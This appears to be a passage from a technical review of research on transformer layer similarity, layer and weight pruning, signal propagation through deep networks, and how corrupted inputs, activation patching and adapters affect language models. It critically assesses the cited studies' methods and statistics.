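Both interventions were catastrophic at the first layer. In Pythia, the attention and MLP steps of a layer run in parallel, so the first MLP depends only on the current token. Lad and colleagues therefore regard the first layer as an extension of the step that converts tokens into vectors. Swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions mostly unchanged. The researchers suggest GPT-2 is more robust because some of its activations were randomly switched off during training, which encourages redundancy, and because each of its layers contains fewer weights.

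These results support the idea that many middle layers can be deleted one at a time with little harm, at least for predicting ordinary text. They provide less support for using similarity to find those layers. If deleting almost any single middle layer does little harm, then almost any rule that avoids the ends of the network will do well when it deletes only one. A better test is whether similarity predicts which middle layers are harmful to delete.

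### A tiny update that decides the answer

Suppose the state entering a layer has length 100, and the layer adds 1 or −1 in a direction that no earlier layer has used. It adds 1 when the correct answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no". The cosine similarity between the layer's input and output is

$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}}=0.99995,$$

so its Block Influence is only 0.00005. But suppose that a later layer depends on that direction alone, and adds a large vector for "yes" or "no" according to its sign. The small update then decides every answer. Without the first layer, the value in that direction is always 0, and the model has no basis for choosing.

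Suppose another layer adds an update of length 100 in a direction that doesn't affect any later layer's result. If the update is perpendicular to the layer's input, the cosine between the layer's input and output is 0.71. Deleting this layer changes no answers, because the sign that determines the answer stays the same. Block Influence therefore ranks the two layers in the wrong order.

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that this failure can occur on any labelled dataset whose inputs all differ. For any such dataset and any positive score $\varepsilon$, however small, there is a transformer that answers every input correctly but gets every answer wrong if one intermediate layer is deleted, even though that layer's score is exactly $\varepsilon$, lower than every other layer's.

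The construction relies on two conditions, both of which the example above satisfies. Later layers must amplify the small change, which is the snowball effect. Some directions of the residual stream must also be irrelevant to the prediction, so that the other layers can make large changes there without contributing to it.

The theorem shows that no cosine similarity, however high, guarantees by itself that a layer is safe to delete. The network in the proof was built for the purpose, so the theorem doesn't show how often trained models contain layers with high similarity that are unsafe to delete. Hinostroza and colleagues think both conditions can arise naturally when someone tests a model on one task, since many of its layers' updates may be irrelevant to that task.

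### Predicted and measured losses

Hinostroza and colleagues tested the cosine score by deleting layers one at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measuring the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They excluded the first two and last two layers, which are clearly important, and compared these changes for the other 28 with each layer's score.

The correlations were −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. As the diagnostic predicts, deleting layers that changed their input more tended to reduce accuracy more. But the relationship was weak, because the squared correlations show that a linear fit to the score would explain 21% of the variation in accuracy for Pythia, 5% for Mistral and 2% for OLMo.

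These values are low partly because the test leaves out the outer layers, whose deletion effects are the easiest to predict from similarity. The correlations would probably be higher for whole networks. Each correlation also combines layers from all ten datasets, which lowers it further. The effect of deleting a layer varied a lot between datasets, but cosine scores hardly varied and so couldn't predict those differences. This is a weakness of the diagnostic itself for anyone who wants to know what a layer does on a particular task.

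Deleting layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems but only about 1% on a set of programming tasks. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on the mathematics problems by about 25% and lowered it on the programming tasks by about 6%. A map of cosine scores does not show these differences between tasks. The use of this measure produced the agreement across tasks that an earlier study cited as evidence that a layer's importance is largely the same for every task.

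The cosine score fails most clearly on OLMo's layer 16, which has one of the lowest scores, yet deleting it reduced accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, fell to chance. Hinostroza and colleagues see this layer as an example of the snowball effect in a trained model. The deletion shows that the layer's small update matters, but they would also need to follow the update through the later layers to show that amplification is the reason.

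They also ranked the layers by cosine score and by measured loss, and the two ranks differed in 93.8% of cases. This figure isn't very informative, because it counts being one place out as an error, and a random ordering of 28 layers would give the wrong rank in 96.4% of cases. The rate of errors they classed as substantial is more useful, at 53.6% of all cases. By that standard, a researcher who judges a layer's importance from its similarity will be seriously wrong more than half the time.

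### Why similarity remains useful for pruning

Removing layers by cosine similarity is much faster than removing them by measured accuracy. Hinostroza and colleagues took 8.6 minutes on average to remove a quarter of Llama 3 8B with cosine similarity, and 4.6 hours with measured accuracy. They estimate that removing half the layers of a 70-billion-weight model by measured accuracy would take between one and nine days on two high-end processors. Computing cosine similarity also doesn't require correct answers, so it works with any collection of text.

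The table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks after a quarter of the model was removed without healing. In the first column of results, the layers to remove were chosen separately for each benchmark, using its own training questions. In the second, they were chosen once, using a mixture of training questions from all eight.

| Criterion for deleting layers | Separate choice for each benchmark | One choice for all |
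|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Smallest loss of accuracy | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Highest cosine similarity | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Smallest change in predicted probabilities | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| Smallest rise in perplexity | 54.9 | 47.1 |

Measured accuracy did best in both settings, but cosine similarity beat several methods that examine the model's output directly. Cosine similarity's average also stayed near 60% whatever text or questions Hinostroza and colleagues used to calculate it, while measured accuracy fell to 50.2% when they used general web text instead of benchmark questions.

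Similarity is therefore a reasonable pruning criterion for someone who needs a smaller general-purpose model and doesn't know which tasks it will face. It can serve this purpose despite the weak correlations for single layers, because a pruning method only has to avoid disastrous choices and find enough layers that can be removed with little loss. An interpretability researcher studying what a particular layer contributes needs the score to be accurate for that layer.

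### Replacing a layer and exchanging two

High similarity can also suggest that two layers do the same job, so that one could stand in for the other. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, distinguishes at least two meanings of this claim and tests each by changing the weights. Replacement overwrites one layer's weights with a copy of the other's, so the copied layer runs twice and the overwritten layer doesn't run at all. Interchange swaps the two layers' weights, so each layer still runs once but at the other's depth.

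For both tests, Garcia measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Either layer can replace the other, so the replacement score is the larger of the two divergences.

Suppose one layer adds information about a sentence's subject and another adds information about its tense, in unrelated directions and without using each other's results. Exchanging the layers changes nothing, but replacing the first with a copy of the second loses the information about the subject and adds the information about tense twice. These layers would therefore be equivalent under the interchange test but not under the replacement test.

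This example also shows that a low interchange score doesn't make either layer redundant. Garcia argues for using the score in pruning on the grounds that, if the order of two layers hardly matters, each layer's update hardly depends on whether the other has run, so deleting one leaves the other's update almost unchanged. But the model still loses the deleted layer's own update, which this argument doesn't address.

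Garcia compared several ways of choosing layers to delete, measuring perplexity on 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. The table gives the percentage increase in perplexity after one, three and five deletions.

| Criterion | Qwen3-8B: 1 | 3 | 5 | Llama 3.1 8B: 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 2.5 | 10.2 | 45.4 | 9.2 | 40.3 | 85.0 |
| Replacement | 11.2 | 48.1 | 116.5 | 9.2 | 39.1 | 84.7 |
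| Block Influence | 2.5 | 20.3 | 259.8 | 24.1 | 489.5 | 764.7 |
| CKA | 9.6 | 24.3 | – | – | – | – |
| Arbitrary choice | 6.6 | 17.2 | – | 20.2 | 40.4 | 142.1 |

On Qwen3-8B, CKA selected layer 7 for deletion, which did nearly four times as much damage as deleting layer 17, the layer selected by interchange. Deleting layer 10, an arbitrary choice, also did less damage than deleting layer 7. Interchange was far better than replacement on this model too, but the two tests tied on Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher therefore can't assume that one kind of equivalence can substitute for the other in a new model.

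Block Influence did as well as interchange for the first deletion on Qwen3-8B, because both selected layer 17. It did badly for five deletions, partly because the layers it selected were close together. Requiring a gap between the deleted layers cut the increase from 260% to 61%. On Llama 3.1 8B, Block Influence was worse than an arbitrary choice every time.

The Llama result is puzzling because Block Influence selected layers 2 to 6 for deletion, whereas it had selected late layers in Llama 2. Fernando and Guitchounts also found that similarity in Llama 3.1 8B rises with depth. A difference in how the studies treat the first token, which has a massive activation, might explain the discrepancy. Whatever the cause, two researchers using Block Influence may delete very different layers.

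Garcia describes the failure of Block Influence as structural, but it didn't occur in every model. In a separate run on Pythia 1.4B, five deletions chosen by Block Influence increased perplexity by 187%, compared with 378% for interchange. The test text is short and each arbitrary choice is a single set of layers, so small differences in the table mean little, but the largest failures are too big to dismiss for these reasons.

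The effect of deleting a layer also depends on which other layers have been deleted. When Garcia deleted layers 5, 13 and 15 from GPT-2 Medium separately, perplexity increased by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which adds up to 17.0%. Deleting all three together increased it by 22.3%. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can make another either more or less important. A ranking from the intact network therefore becomes less reliable with each deletion, so they recalculated their scores after every step.

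### Similar layers that are far apart

In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) use similarity to keep a varied selection of layers instead of only deleting the lowest-scoring ones. They calculate the similarity between the output states of every pair of layers and group similar layers, which need not be neighbours. They then keep the layer with the highest Block Influence in each group, delete the rest and fine-tune the model.

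They deleted half the layers in each of 13 models with 1.6 to 14 billion weights. Perplexity was lower than with ShortGPT's selection of layers in 12 of the 13, and the difference was statistically significant in ten. The exception was Mistral 7B, where perplexity was 13.4% higher. The models were fine-tuned the same way under both methods, so the gains came from the choice of layers.

Block Influence was still useful for choosing which layer to keep within each group. For Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the highest-scoring layer gave a perplexity of 35, while keeping the layer most similar to the rest of its group gave 450. Low-scoring layers may often be good candidates for removal, but choosing layers only by this score can remove too many from one part of the network.

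Usama and Jung motivate the method by showing that 3.6 to 15.9 times as many distant pairs of layers as neighbouring pairs have a CKA of at least 0.8. This is mostly because there are more distant pairs. Llama 3.1 8B has 31 neighbouring pairs, all of them similar, and 465 distant pairs, of which 376 (81%) are similar. In Qwen3-4B, 91% of neighbouring pairs reach the threshold, but only 19% of distant pairs do. Similarity is still mostly local, although it often extends well beyond the next layer.

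They also call the layers in a group "functionally equivalent", which is a stronger claim than the measurement supports. CKA compares the accumulated states after two layers, which can be similar even if the layers' updates have nothing in common. The better perplexities show that the grouping is useful for pruning, but not that the layers in a group compute the same thing.

### Effects on later layers and later tokens

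Deleting a layer can damage a prediction directly, by removing something the output step uses, or indirectly, by changing the inputs of later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, separated these effects in Llama 3.1 70B. They ran GSM8K mathematics problems through the model with and without one layer skipped, and measured how much the updates of all the later layers changed relative to their normal size.

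Skipping a layer in the first half of the network often substantially changed the updates made by later layers, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. The late layers were still about as important as the early ones for predicting the next token. Their updates are added to the residual stream, which feeds the output step, so a late layer's update can affect the prediction even if no later layer uses it.

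In a second experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at the earlier tokens of a problem and measured the effect only on later ones, so any effect had to travel through attention. This time, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction for the current token and produces few intermediate results for later use.

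The size of the updates relative to the stream fits this division. It was fairly steady through the first half of the network, fell sharply near the middle and grew again in the last few layers. A similarity curve would correctly show that most late layers change the stream less, but these layers are not dispensable, because the current prediction still depends on them.

These experiments also suggest another explanation for the drop in GSM8K scores after pruning, from which Gromov and colleagues infer that deep layers help with reasoning. When Csordás and colleagues replaced a token's state with an uninformative average in Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers in an arithmetic problem mattered only up to about the middle of the network, and later steps of the calculation didn't use later layers. Pruning may therefore have lowered GSM8K scores by making each predicted token less accurate, since one wrong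 digit can make the whole answer wrong.

Most of the results come from ten problems. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest effect over all tokens and problems, rather than the average, to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally. This strengthens the evidence that late layers have weak effects, since even the largest were small, but the strong effects of early layers may not be typical.

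### Removing weights instead of layers

A milder form of compression keeps every layer but sets some of the weights in each to zero. Common methods give every layer the same sparsity, or share of zeros, which makes sense only if this harms all layers equally. *Adaptive Layer Sparsity for Large Language Models via Activation Correlation Assessment* (Li, Li et al., 2024) uses similarity between layers to set a different sparsity for each one.

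They calculate a redundancy score for every pair of layers, with $X_i$ as the activation matrix of layer $i$:

$$RM(X_i,X_j)=\frac{\|X_i^\top X_j\|^2}{\|X_i^\top X_i\|\,\|X_j^\top X_j\|}.$$

This has the same form as linear CKA, although the paper derives it as an approximation to mutual information and doesn't specify centred columns. The method adds up each layer's scores with all the other layers to get a total $\rho_i$, then converts it to a coefficient, $\omega_i=e^{-\rho_i/\mu}$, where $\mu$ controls how much the coefficients differ between layers. An optimisation program then divides the permitted number of weights among the layers, leaving more in those that are less redundant. The calculation takes 20 minutes for a model with 70 billion weights.

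Li and colleagues report that combining the method with existing ways of choosing which weights to remove gives better results than uniform sparsity for Llama and OPT models. But their account of why it works is inconsistent. They write in one passage that models with more independent layers perform better, and in another that more redundancy goes with lower perplexity, which would mean the opposite.

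The score also reflects the similarity that accumulation produces. In a 32-layer network with equal, unrelated updates, $\rho_i$ would be 3.1 for the first layer, 18.7 for layer 20 and 15.5 for the last. The method would therefore remove more weights from the later layers than from the first even if every layer contributed equally. This may still help, because errors introduced early pass through more layers, but the benefit wouldn't show that the method had found redundant computation. *DLP* (2025) instead sets each layer's sparsity from its weights and input activations. At 70% sparsity, it lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 7B by 7.79 compared with the best earlier methods.

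A small local change is an unreliable guide in weight pruning too. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) removed half the weights from each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. They measured each layer's local error, the average squared change in its output caused by its own missing weights. They measured the total damage by testing how well sparse autoencoders trained on the intact model still worked on the pruned model's activations.

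The middle layers had the smallest local errors but the most damage when averaged over all the measures and pruning methods. Gupte and colleagues attribute this damage to errors carried from earlier layers through the residual stream. The table shows the percentage fall in explained variance, the share of the activations' variation that the autoencoders could reproduce. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda and SparseGPT also take account of the activations that the weights multiply.

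| Pruning method | Layers 0–8 | Layers 9–17 | Layers 18–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 6.2% | 11.2% | 13.1% |
| Wanda | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| SparseGPT | 2.8% | 5.5% | 3.4% |

Wanda and SparseGPT damaged the middle layers most. With magnitude pruning, the late layers did worse on this measure, so the pattern is less uniform than it appears from the averages. If accumulated error were the only cause, the damage would also be greatest at the end of the network, where errors from every earlier layer arrive. Gupte and colleagues suggest that late layers depend less on information from earlier ones, but their theory doesn't explain the difference.

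A first practical test kept the average sparsity at about 50% but removed only 20% of the weights from early layers, increasing the share to 60% by the middle of the network and holding it there to the end. Compared with uniform pruning, perplexity fell from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT. The model improved even though its middle layers lost more weights, as expected if much of the damage comes from earlier layers.

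## How a change in the input grows or fades from layer to layer

A typing error changes a text only slightly, but each layer can enlarge or shrink the resulting difference in activations. Researchers track this difference by comparing two inputs at the same layer instead of one input at two layers. They can use a simple theory to predict how the difference changes with depth in wide networks with random weights, but they have to measure it in trained networks.

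### The correlation map in random networks

*Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* analyses fully connected networks with random weights and biases and no skip connections. In a very wide layer, each unit sums so many random terms that chance differences average out. The correlation between two inputs at one layer then determines their correlation at the next.

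Let each weight have variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the number of units in the previous layer, and let each bias (a constant added to a unit's total) have variance $\sigma_b^2$. The networks in the paper's simulations use tanh, an S-shaped function that keeps every activation between −1 and 1. In these networks the length of an input's vector settles at a fixed value, often within four layers. From then on, the correlation $c_\ell$ between two inputs follows

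$$c_{\ell+1}=\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(u_1)\phi(u_2)]+\sigma_b^2}{q^*}.$$

Here $\phi$ is the nonlinear function, $q^*$ is the variance that the units' totals settle to, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are normally distributed with variance $q^*$ and correlation $c_\ell$. This correlation is between the totals, before $\phi$ is applied.

Two identical inputs stay identical, so the map always sends a correlation of 1 to 1. What happens to two nearly identical inputs depends on the slope of the map at that point:

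$$\chi_1=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'(u)^2].$$

If two inputs have a correlation of $1-\varepsilon$, their correlation at the next layer is about $1-\chi_1\varepsilon$. For inputs that start with a correlation of 0.99, the shortfall from 1 is 0.01. With a slope $\chi_1$ of 0.9, the shortfall shrinks to about 0.001 after 20 layers, and the inputs merge. With a slope of 1.1, it grows to roughly 0.07, and the inputs separate. The slope is also the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a single disturbance, on average.

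The network is in the ordered phase when the slope is below 1 and in the chaotic phase when it is above 1. Both phases destroy information about how similar the inputs were, because every pair ends up at the same correlation, which is 1 in the ordered phase and a lower value $c^*$ in the chaotic phase. Larger weights lower $c^*$, eventually to 0.

Schoenholz and colleagues used the map to predict how deep a trainable network can be. The correlation's distance from its final value shrinks as $e^{-\ell/\xi_c}$, where the depth scale $\xi_c$ is the number of layers over which that distance falls by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. In the ordered phase $\xi_c=-1/\ln\chi_1$, so a slope $\chi_1$ of 0.9 gives a depth scale of 9.5 layers and a slope of 0.99 gives 99.5. They trained networks with 10 to 300 layers on handwritten digits and small photographs. Training worked up to a depth of about six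 depth scales, though they had no explanation for the number six. That limit would be 57 layers for a slope of 0.9 and 597 for a slope of 0.99.

The same slope governs how gradients change as they propagate backwards through the network during training. They vanish with distance in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase, so very deep networks of this kind are trainable only near a slope of 1, the "edge of chaos".

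Dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes this balance between growth and fading. Two passes of the same input with different units switched off no longer match, so their correlation can't stay at 1. In experiments by Schoenholz and colleagues, switching off 1% of units limited trainable depth to about 100 layers.

The loss of information is visible in reconstructions of the input. Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger (2024), in *Opening the Black Box*, trained small auxiliary networks to rebuild the input image from the activations of each layer of a random network. When the random network was far from the edge of chaos, different digits produced the same rebuilt image within a few layers. They also point out that the edge in networks of realistic width is not where the theory predicts, because the theory assumes infinitely wide layers.

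### Three layers of ReLU

The theory of Schoenholz and colleagues doesn't cover units without an upper limit, because the length of a vector may then never settle. The most common example is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With no biases and $\sigma_w^2=2$, the usual starting point for ReLU networks, the length does stay constant, and the map can be written out exactly:

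$$c_{\ell+1}=\frac{\sqrt{1-c_\ell^2}+c_\ell(\pi-\arccos c_\ell)}{\pi}.$$

If two unrelated inputs have totals with a variance of 1, and the weight variance is 2, their correlation at the next layer is 0.32. ReLU produces only zeros and positive numbers, with an average of 0.40. Because the totals are unrelated, the average product of the two inputs' activations is $0.40^2$, or 0.16. Multiplying this by the weight variance gives 0.32.

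The next two layers raise the correlation to 0.49 and then 0.60. It reaches 0.87 after ten layers and 0.97 after thirty. The inputs were uncorrelated and the network is untrained. The similarity comes entirely from ReLU giving all inputs positive activations.

The slope of this map is $(\pi-\arccos c)/\pi$, which is 0.5 at a correlation of 0 and exactly 1 at a correlation of 1. By the slope rule the network is at the edge of chaos, yet any two different inputs still merge, because the map raises every correlation below 1. The gap between their correlation and 1 eventually shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ell^2$, so doubling the depth cuts it to about a quarter, whereas in the ordered phase it shrinks exponentially. *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks* (2018) derives the slope for ReLU networks with random noise on their units. Noise lowers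 the slope, so differences between inputs last for fewer layers.

### What skip connections change

With a skip connection, a layer can alter the correlation between two inputs only through its update. Suppose the update is unrelated to the stream and $k$ times as long, and that a random ReLU layer produces it. If $g(c)$ is the ReLU map above, the new correlation is

$$c_{\ell+1}=\frac{c_\ell+k^2g(c_\ell)}{1+k^2}.$$

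With $k^2=0.1$, the update is about 32% as long as the stream, and the correlation between two unrelated inputs rises to only 0.03, 0.06 and 0.08 after one, two and three layers. Each layer changes the correlation one eleventh as much as a layer without a skip connection would. If the updates shrink relative to the stream as it grows, as they tend to in pre-norm transformers, the correlation rises even more slowly.

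Gadhikar and Burkholz (2022), in *Dynamical Isometry for Residual Networks*, also conclude that skip connections in random ReLU residual networks slow the merging but don't stop it. In a test on CIFAR-10 images, the correlation between two inputs rose through five residual blocks with the usual initialization methods. It stayed constant with their own method, which initializes each block to preserve lengths and distances.

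Another way to keep the correlation constant is to start with every update at zero, so that each block initially leaves its input unchanged. In an 18-layer network, this gave the lowest accuracy of the settings that Gadhikar and Burkholz compared. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the network's initial features. Preserving the similarity between inputs helps a signal travel through the network, but the layers also have to change the signal to compute anything.

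All these results describe networks before training. The derivations assume that each layer's weights are independent of the other layers' weights and of the inputs, whereas training adjusts all the weights together on the same examples. A trained classifier should bring two pictures of cats closer together and move a cat and a dog apart, even if both pairs start with the same correlation. A map that predicts the next layer's correlation from the current one alone can't do both, because it gives both pairs the same result. The theory is therefore a good guide to whether a plain network can start learning, but not to how a particular change in the input grows or fades in a trained one.

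### Clean and corrupted text in trained models

Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured what happens in five trained language models when the input contains errors. They corrupted GSM8K school math problems in six ways: typing errors, scanning errors, stray spaces, switched capitals, speech-like substitutions, and homophones such as "their" for "there". Most corruptions affected 5% or 10% of characters, and homophones replaced 20% of eligible words.

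For each problem, they averaged the token vectors at a given layer separately for the clean and corrupted versions, and defined the divergence as 1 minus the cosine between the two averages. The divergence is 0 if the corruption doesn't change the direction of the average.

In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2 9B, the divergence started large, and later layers reduced it by 20% to 60%. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, it started small and grew towards the output, except for homophones, where it had shrunk by 35% to 40% by the last layer.

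The late build-up was stronger in larger models. Labiosa and colleagues divided the average divergence in the deepest third of the layers by the average in the shallowest third, and got 1.6, 2.9 and 4.1 for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights, and 2.1 and 5.3 for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion. The shape of the curve hardly depended on the task. In the two models they checked, ranking the layers by divergence gave nearly the same order on GSM8K as on two other sets of questions.

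The two patterns only loosely resemble the ordered and chaotic phases of the theory. The theory describes one rule applied at every layer, while in these models the treatment of a disturbance changes with depth. A small change can also fade in one part of a network and grow in another. For example, when Fernando and Guitchounts displaced states in Llama, the states recovered better from some layers than from others.

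Averaging over tokens may account for part of the difference between the models, because a massive activation at the first token, as in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, can dominate the average. A clean text and its corrupted copy usually share that token, so the divergence would look small wherever the massive activation is present, even if the other tokens' vectors differed a lot. Scaling the token vectors before averaging would test this.

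A model with a larger divergence doesn't necessarily fail more often, either. With three further kinds of typing error, the final-layer divergence was about five times as large in Llama 3 8B (0.066 to 0.105) as in Phi-3.5 (0.016 to 0.023). Yet Llama still solved 87% to 90% of the problems it had solved in their clean form, while Phi-3.5 solved 60% to 72%.

### Where restoring the clean activations helps

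Labiosa and colleagues used activation patching to find the layers that matter for a failure. They took problems that a model solved in their clean form but got wrong in their corrupted form. One layer at a time, they replaced the corrupted run's activations with the clean ones and counted how many answers became correct again.

They also patched all the layers at once, which should restore nearly every answer if the method works. They accepted a model's results only if this restored at least 80% of the answers. Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 8B passed. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation, across layers, between how far the corruption moves the activations and how many answers patching restores.

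| Model | Where divergence is largest | Answers restored by patching all layers | Divergence and restored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | Early | 100% | −0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Late | 90% | −0.72 |
| Mistral 7B | Late | At most 65% | −0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Late | 67% | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Early | 60% | 0.39 |

Patching worked best at layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and at layer 1 in Llama. In both models, it helped least at the layers where activations changed most. This suggests that input sensitivity and causal responsibility are different properties. If they were the same, the change in a layer's activations would correlate strongly and positively with the benefit of patching it.

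These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Neighbouring layers have similar values, so Labiosa and colleagues estimate that the layers of one model count as only three to five independent observations. If one quantity tends to rise with depth and another tends to fall, their rank correlation will be strongly negative even if they are unrelated. The patching tests were also small, with 50 problems for Phi-3.5 and 100 for Llama.

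Only two models passed the check, and the results for the other three conflict. Labiosa and colleagues attribute Gemma's positive correlation to unreliable patching. By the same standard, Mistral's negative correlation can't count as support.

The correlation of −0.88 for Phi-3.5 is also hard to reconcile with the description of its divergence curve. If divergence and patching success are both highest in the early layers, they should correlate positively. A correlation of −0.88 is possible if divergence spikes only in the first layer or two and is then lowest where patching works best, but then "early" would refer to a very small part of the network.

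Early patches may work better partly because of how transformers generate long answers. For each new token, attention at every layer reads that layer's activations for the problem's tokens. An early patch corrects these activations in almost all the layers, whereas a late patch corrects them in only the last few. Early patches would then restore more answers even if the early layers had no special part in the failure. In Qwen2.5 14B, which passed the check with 85%, patching restored 73% of answers in the first third of the network, 71% in the middle and 42% in the last. Inserting random activations restored 20.5%, so some of these successes aren't due to the clean activations.

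Labiosa and colleagues also looked for the depth at which divergence separates the problems a model still solves from those it now fails. In Phi-3.5 the two groups were almost indistinguishable up to layer 14, and the gap was widest from layer 28 on. In the other models, the gap was also widest in deep layers. The layer that patching identifies as responsible for an error is therefore different from the layer whose divergence best predicts failure.

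### Repairing the damage with adapters

A third way to find the responsible layers is to test where a repair works. Labiosa and colleagues froze each model and added an adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to a window of about five layers. They trained the adapter on corrupted problems with correct solutions, then tested the model on 500 corrupted problems. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

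| Layers with an adapter | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | – |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Most of the adapters made the models worse at the task they were trained for. The deepest window was the safest place for an adapter in all three models, but the best gain was only 1.1 points. Mistral got worse whichever window the adapters were in, probably because they learned too fast. Adapters had almost no effect on Gemma.

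In the experiments by Labiosa and colleagues, the middle of the network was the worst place for an adapter, and patching success didn't predict that. Patching identified layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5, where adapters lowered the score by about one point, while adapters at layers 10 to 14 lowered it by more than five. In a second set of training runs, which added layers 10 to 14 for Llama, that window was Llama's worst too, at −12.2 points. The table supports a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the layers the diagnostics identify are the worst places for a repair.

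They explain this by noting that an adapter changes the input of every later layer, even on clean text that the model already handled well. They call this cascade disruption and measured it by comparing the activations of the adapted and original models on clean problems. The activations were identical before the adapter's window and different at every layer after it. Total disruption was largest for adapters in the earliest windows, but those adapters didn't reduce accuracy the most. Greater disruption was correlated with lower accuracy in all four models they measured (rank correlations of −0.43 to −0.66), but with six windows per model, none of these correlations is statistically significant.

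The effect almost disappeared on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where the only clear loss was 1.8 points for layers 10 to 14 of Phi-3.5. Labiosa and colleagues suggest that small errors add up over a long written solution, which a multiple-choice answer doesn't need. They haven't tested tasks of intermediate length.

Patching restores the exact clean activations on only the input that needs them, whereas an adapter has to learn a correction from examples and applies it to every input. Patching a layer can therefore work very well even if an adapter at the same layer works poorly.

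In one test, they measured the length of each layer's update relative to the stream, which largely determines the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output. Across layers, the correlation between this ratio and how well an adapter worked was −0.52 in Phi-3.5, 0.39 in Llama and 0.43 in Mistral. A researcher who used similarity to place an adapter would therefore need one rule for Phi-3.5 and the opposite rule for Llama and Mistral. These modest correlations are also doubtful, because they use adapter results from before the team found an error in its scoring. The original test cut answers off after 100 tokens and marked unfinished solutions as wrong, which favoured adapters that made the model write less. One apparent gain of 7.3 points became a loss of 3.5 once the models had room to finish.

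### The Jacobian as a measure of sensitivity

Comparing clean and corrupted text shows the effect of particular errors. To describe a layer's response to every possible small change at once, researchers use its Jacobian. This is a matrix $J$ with a row for each output unit and a column for each input unit, and each entry gives the rate at which that output changes with that input. A small change $v$ in the layer's input becomes $Jv$ in its output, with squared length

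$$\|Jv\|^2=v^\top J^\top J\,v.$$

The matrix $J^\top J$, called the pullback metric, gives the stretch in every direction and generally differs from one input to another. The stretch in squared length, averaged over random directions and random weights, is the slope $\chi_1$ of the correlation map.

A residual layer that computes $x+f(x)$ has the Jacobian $I+J_f$, where the identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection and $J_f$ is the Jacobian of the update $f$. The update can be small but steep, so the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, which depends on the size of $f(x)$, can be high even when the layer's sensitivity to changes in its input, which depends on how steeply $f$ changes, is far from that of the identity.

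For example, suppose a layer has a single unit and computes $x+\sin(2\pi x)$, and a researcher tests it on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. The sine is zero at each of them, so the output equals the input, and every similarity measure gives a perfect score. Deleting the layer would change nothing on these inputs. But the slope at each input is $1+2\pi$, about 7.3. If the input changes from 1 to 1.01, the output changes from 1 to 1.073. No measure calculated from the activations recorded at these four inputs can detect this growth, because those activations contain no information about how the layer behaves between the inputs.

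### Similar activations, different sensitivities

In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) build a similarity measure on this distinction. They choose a set of directions in which the input may change, such as the main directions in which images differ. For each layer, they calculate the pullback metric from the network's input to that layer and average it over many images. Two layers score 1 if their averages are identical, which means they are equally sensitive to every change in the chosen set.

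The measure can differ from CKA in both directions. Two layers may arrange a set of images in the same way but respond differently to small changes in them. Conversely, moving one group of images by a constant amount in activation space can lower CKA considerably without changing any Jacobian, because an image and its slightly altered copy shift by the same amount.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tested the measure by repeating the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues on eight layers from each of ten small image networks. Matching layers by sensitivity gave the right layer 93.8% of the time when they used 768 main directions of variation between images, and 85.1% with random directions. Matching by linear CKA was right 94.4% of the time, so the new measure was no better at telling layers apart. When they ignored the total amount of sensitivity and compared only how it was spread over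 the main directions, its accuracy fell to 78.1%.

Sensitivity scores fell faster than CKA as the distance between layers increased. This fits the idea that neighbouring layers can arrange inputs similarly while responding differently to small changes in them. But the two scores have different scales, so a faster fall in one doesn't by itself mean that more has changed.

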